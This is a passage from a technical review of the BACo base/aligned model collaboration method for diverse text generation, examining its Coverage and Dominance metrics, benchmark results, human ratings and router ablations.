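For example, the area under a curve through the points (0, 0.8), (0.5, 0.6) and (1, 0) is 0.35 + 0.15, so the curve's Coverage is 0.50.

**Dominance** measures how often a method is the best. Wang and colleagues plot the settings of all methods on one graph and keep the Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting beats on both quality and diversity. A method's Dominance is the share of the frontier that it contributes, combined over the two axes. A method that always comes a close second can have high Coverage but a Dominance of zero.

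Semantic Coverage is an average over several measures of semantic diversity, such as embedding distance, the Vendi score and semantic entropy. Wang and colleagues pair each with two measures of quality, a reward model's score and perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the aligned model. A text on an unusual subject can score poorly on perplexity because the aligned model would rarely write about that subject. Semantic Coverage therefore doesn't measure how many subjects a handoff preserves, though it is useful for comparing methods.

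### Short answers, conversations and stories

Wang and colleagues tested short requests from NoveltyBench, real conversations from WildChat, and a set of long stories called Narrative-Discourse. They sampled ten responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B and its aligned version. The table shows semantic Coverage:

| Method | NoveltyBench | WildChat | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.142 | 0.000 | 0.153 |
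| Aligned model alone | 0.128 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Nudging | 0.161 | 0.387 | 0.194 |
| BACo | 0.452 | 0.454 | 0.174 |

The NoveltyBench results fit the worry about forks. Nudging did little better than the aligned model alone, while BACo's Coverage was nearly three times as high. But answers to NoveltyBench prompts are often short, and the most uncertain word may be the answer itself, such as a job or a city. Nudging would then let the aligned model choose the answer. The result shows that it matters which model writes the uncertain words, but it doesn't show that greetings or connecting words are responsible.

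On WildChat, nudging came much closer to BACo and had five times the Coverage of the aligned model. This would be very unlikely if an aligned word at an uncertain position always brought back the aligned model's modes. Longer answers may give the base model more chances to change direction between the aligned words.

On long stories, nudging did slightly better than BACo. Wang and colleagues write that BACo outperforms all baselines on these stories, but this is true only for their overall Coverage, which includes variety of wording. The aligned model alone contributed 41.2% of the semantic frontier for stories, compared with 24.2% for BACo.

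The lead also depends on the model family. With Olmo2-7B and its aligned version, nudging had an overall Coverage of 0.281 on NoveltyBench, compared with 0.236 for BACo with the -P-PUNC rule. But BACo had a much higher Dominance, 44.0% compared with 5.5%, so its best settings were better than those of nudging, although it did less well across the whole range. These figures combine variety of wording and meaning, so they don't show which method kept more subjects.

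BACo modestly increased diversity in a test on a larger model. Wang and colleagues used the prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* and set BACo's threshold so that its output matched the quality of min-p sampling from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With BACo, 15% of response pairs had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p sampling. Most pairs were still quite similar, although part of that similarity may come from their shared style.

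### Different plots with nearly the same score

The measures may partly explain the low scores on stories. For a prompt that asks for the rest of a story about a hunchbacked torturer in medieval France, the semantic entropy was 2.06 for the aligned model's ten stories and 2.10 for BACo's. If these values are in nats, the maximum for ten texts is 2.30, so nearly every story already counted as different from the others and there was little room for a higher score.

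Wang and colleagues print three randomly chosen stories from each group. In all three of the aligned model's stories, the king falls and the queen takes power or shares it with Quasi. The mixed stories have less in common. Quasi becomes pope in one and a royal cook in another. In the third, knights report an attack on the palace, and Quasi's jealous friend wants his old job back. Three stories per group are too few for a firm conclusion, but these plots differ more than the entropy scores suggest.

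The printed stories all start with Quasi's name, so the first word left the plot open. In one mixed story, the reader learns right after the name that he "ends up becoming a monk, and then eventually a high-ranking pope". But the prompt had already supplied the characters and the conflict, so the models could vary only what happened next.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the stories varied in structure. One score compares where five turning points occur in each story, and another compares how emotional intensity rises and falls. At similar quality, the mixed stories varied more than the aligned model's on both scores. But these scores are a poor measure of the range of subjects, because the timing of turning points can differ between stories with the same plot and match between stories with different plots.

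### One opening and eleven jobs

The best illustration of a shared opening with varied content is the prompt "Name one reputed job." The printed answers by the aligned model and by BACo all begin with "One reputed job is". These are the jobs they name:

| Job | Aligned model, 10 answers | BACo, 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | 7 | 3 |
| Pilot | 3 | 0 |
| Doctor | 0 | 4 |
| Teacher | 0 | 3 |
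| Other jobs, named once each | 0 | 8 |
| No usable answer | 0 | 2 |

The other jobs include police officer, art conservator and cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant. The two unusable answers are fragments that look like text from a website. The mixed answers name 11 different jobs, but the comparison isn't quite fair because there are twice as many mixed answers. A random ten of the 18 usable answers would contain about seven different jobs on average, which is still far more than two.

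The reported semantic entropy rises from 0.57 to 2.60, but the second number is hard to interpret. A split of seven data scientists and three pilots has an entropy of 0.61 nats or 0.88 bits, so the aligned model's score of 0.57 appears to be in nats. But the entropy of ten answers can be at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The score of 2.60 may cover all 20 printed answers, for which the maximum is 3.00 nats, or it may use a different logarithm base. Wang and colleagues don't say which. The base model alone scored only 1.36, although its printed answers have very little in common, possibly because this version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its probability.

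Counting the jobs directly avoids the problem. The entropy of the 18 usable answers is 2.22 nats, equivalent to about nine equally common jobs, compared with 1.8 for the aligned model.

The aligned model's most common opening clearly didn't always lead to its most common answer in the mixed texts. But "One reputed job is" only repeats the request, so it doesn't rule out any job. The next words may favour some jobs over others. Two mixed answers continue with "that of", and both name a data scientist, as do the two answers by the aligned model that contain this phrase. Only one of the other 18 mixed answers names a data scientist. "That of" could therefore be a small stylistic fork, but the pattern could also be a coincidence, or the aligned model may have written both the phrase and the job. Resampling from "One reputed job is that of" with the base model would distinguish between these explanations.

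### What human readers noticed

Four computer science students compared BACo with the aligned model. For each of 20 prompts per dataset, they saw three responses from each method and judged which group was more varied in format and which was more varied in content. Format included openings, framing phrases, lists and tone. Content meant ideas, themes and approaches. The table shows how often they preferred BACo:

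| Judgement | NoveltyBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| More varied format | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| More varied content | 77.1% | 58.4% |

The advantage in content was large for the short requests but small for real conversations, where BACo's responses differed more clearly in presentation. If all four students judged all 20 prompts, each dataset had 80 judgements. If those were independent, chance alone would produce a result at least as far from 50% as 58.4% about one time in eight. Judgements of the same responses aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than that. The students also agreed little about diversity, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.268, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

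The baseline makes the comparison harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues chose settings that gave both methods similar reward-model scores. In the example they print, the aligned model ran at a temperature of 1.45, and two of its three responses turn into gibberish. The instructions told the students to prefer the other group if gibberish made a group's diversity hard to judge, so some of BACo's wins may reflect the aligned model's failure at a high temperature. The students also rated BACo's quality at 4.04 out of 5 on NoveltyBench, compared with 2.83 for the aligned model, so human readers didn't find the two groups equally good.

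In this example, a woman in Corfu wants an email that invites her boyfriend in Munich to visit. All three mixed responses start with "Here's a draft email you can use as a starting point", while the aligned model's openings vary slightly. The students still judged the mixed group to be more varied, so they evidently didn't base that judgement on the opening sentence. The gibberish in the other group may have influenced them.

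### Random routing and other comparisons

If BACo works because the base model writes the forks, a router that uses the base model's uncertainty should do much better than one that picks a model at random. Wang and colleagues compared several routers on NoveltyBench:

| Router | When the aligned model writes | Semantic Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| -P-PUNC | At punctuation and where the base model is sure | 0.452 |
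| -H-PUNC | The same, with entropy as the measure of certainty | 0.427 |
| -RAND | At random | 0.409 |
| -P-FC | At function words and where the base model is sure | 0.406 |
| -P | Where the base model is sure | 0.397 |
| -FC | At function words | 0.382 |
| -JUDGE | Where a third model sees no room for variety or rejects the base model's word | 0.254 |

Random routing did slightly better than -P, even though -P gives every uncertain position after the first word to the base model. This suggests that much of BACo's gain comes from letting the base model write some of the words while the aligned model always starts the text and controls when it ends. But random routing also gives the base model many of the forks, or half of them if it picks the base model half the time.

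Wang and colleagues argue that random routing mainly adds nonsense, which makes the wording more varied but not the meaning. Their results for Dominance, the share of the frontier a method contributes, support this when diversity is measured by semantic entropy. Random routing contributed nothing on that measure, so another method was always at least as good. Across all semantic measures, however, it contributed 17.0% of the frontier, twice as much as -P. The claim that random routing doesn't add variety of meaning therefore depends heavily on the measure.

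The two rules for stylistic tokens bear more directly on the question of connecting words. Adding the -FC rule to -P raised semantic Coverage slightly, from 0.397 to 0.406, though it should have lowered Coverage if function words carried the aligned model's modes into the text. Adding the -PUNC rule raised it more, to 0.452. The difference could mean that function words reduce variety somewhat and punctuation doesn't. It could also be noise, since the paper reports no uncertainty for these numbers and, according to the appendix, the two rules perform about equally well. Coverage also combines diversity with quality, so higher quality could hide a small reduction in the range of subjects.

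The poor result for -JUDGE is surprising because this router comes closest to looking for forks. A third model reads the text so far and decides whether more than one next word would be valid. Its instructions include the example "Lily was a shy and", which could continue with "kind" or "curious". Both words are valid but may lead to the same story. The judge therefore finds places where the wording can vary, many of which may not be forks.

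Another comparison replaced the base model with a second aligned model and kept the -P-PUNC router. Semantic Coverage dropped from 0.452 to 0.006. So switching between models is not enough to produce variety, and the base model's broader distribution must be the source. Both aligned models were from the Llama 3 family, so they may have shared many modes.

### Who should write the first words

In BACo's texts with -P-PUNC, the base model's share was highest near the start and then fell on all three datasets, as did the number of switches between models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models become more confident as the text grows. Only the first word is certain to come from the aligned model, and the base model writes many of the words that follow. BACo's results show that answers can vary even when the aligned model writes the first word, but they are much weaker evidence about what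 happens when it writes the full opening sentence.

Wang and colleagues didn't test what happens if the base model writes the first word or if the aligned model writes the first ten. The chapter on BACo in Yang's dissertation has no section on such a test either. Comparing nudging with BACo can't replace that test, because the aligned model usually writes the first word in both. The two methods differ mainly in which model writes the later uncertain words.

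Neither Kim and No nor Springer and colleagues had a base model continue an opening written by an aligned model, so their experiments leave the same gap.

In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate language model to choose which version of a model writes the next segment, with pretrained and aligned versions among the candidates. Their method, Switch Generation, outperformed eight other ways of combining models by 12.9% on average across 18 datasets. This result measures how well the models did, so it doesn't show whether their answers became more varied.

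*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a system in which the aligned model only selects among candidate texts. On Reddit conversations, the selected replies were nearly as varied as the base model's own. Since the aligned model writes nothing, its habitual openings can't narrow what follows, but it could still narrow the range of subjects by repeatedly selecting familiar ones. The test's measures compare whole replies, so differences in wording also affect the results. No published study appears to vary only which model writes the opening and then count the subjects of the finished texts.
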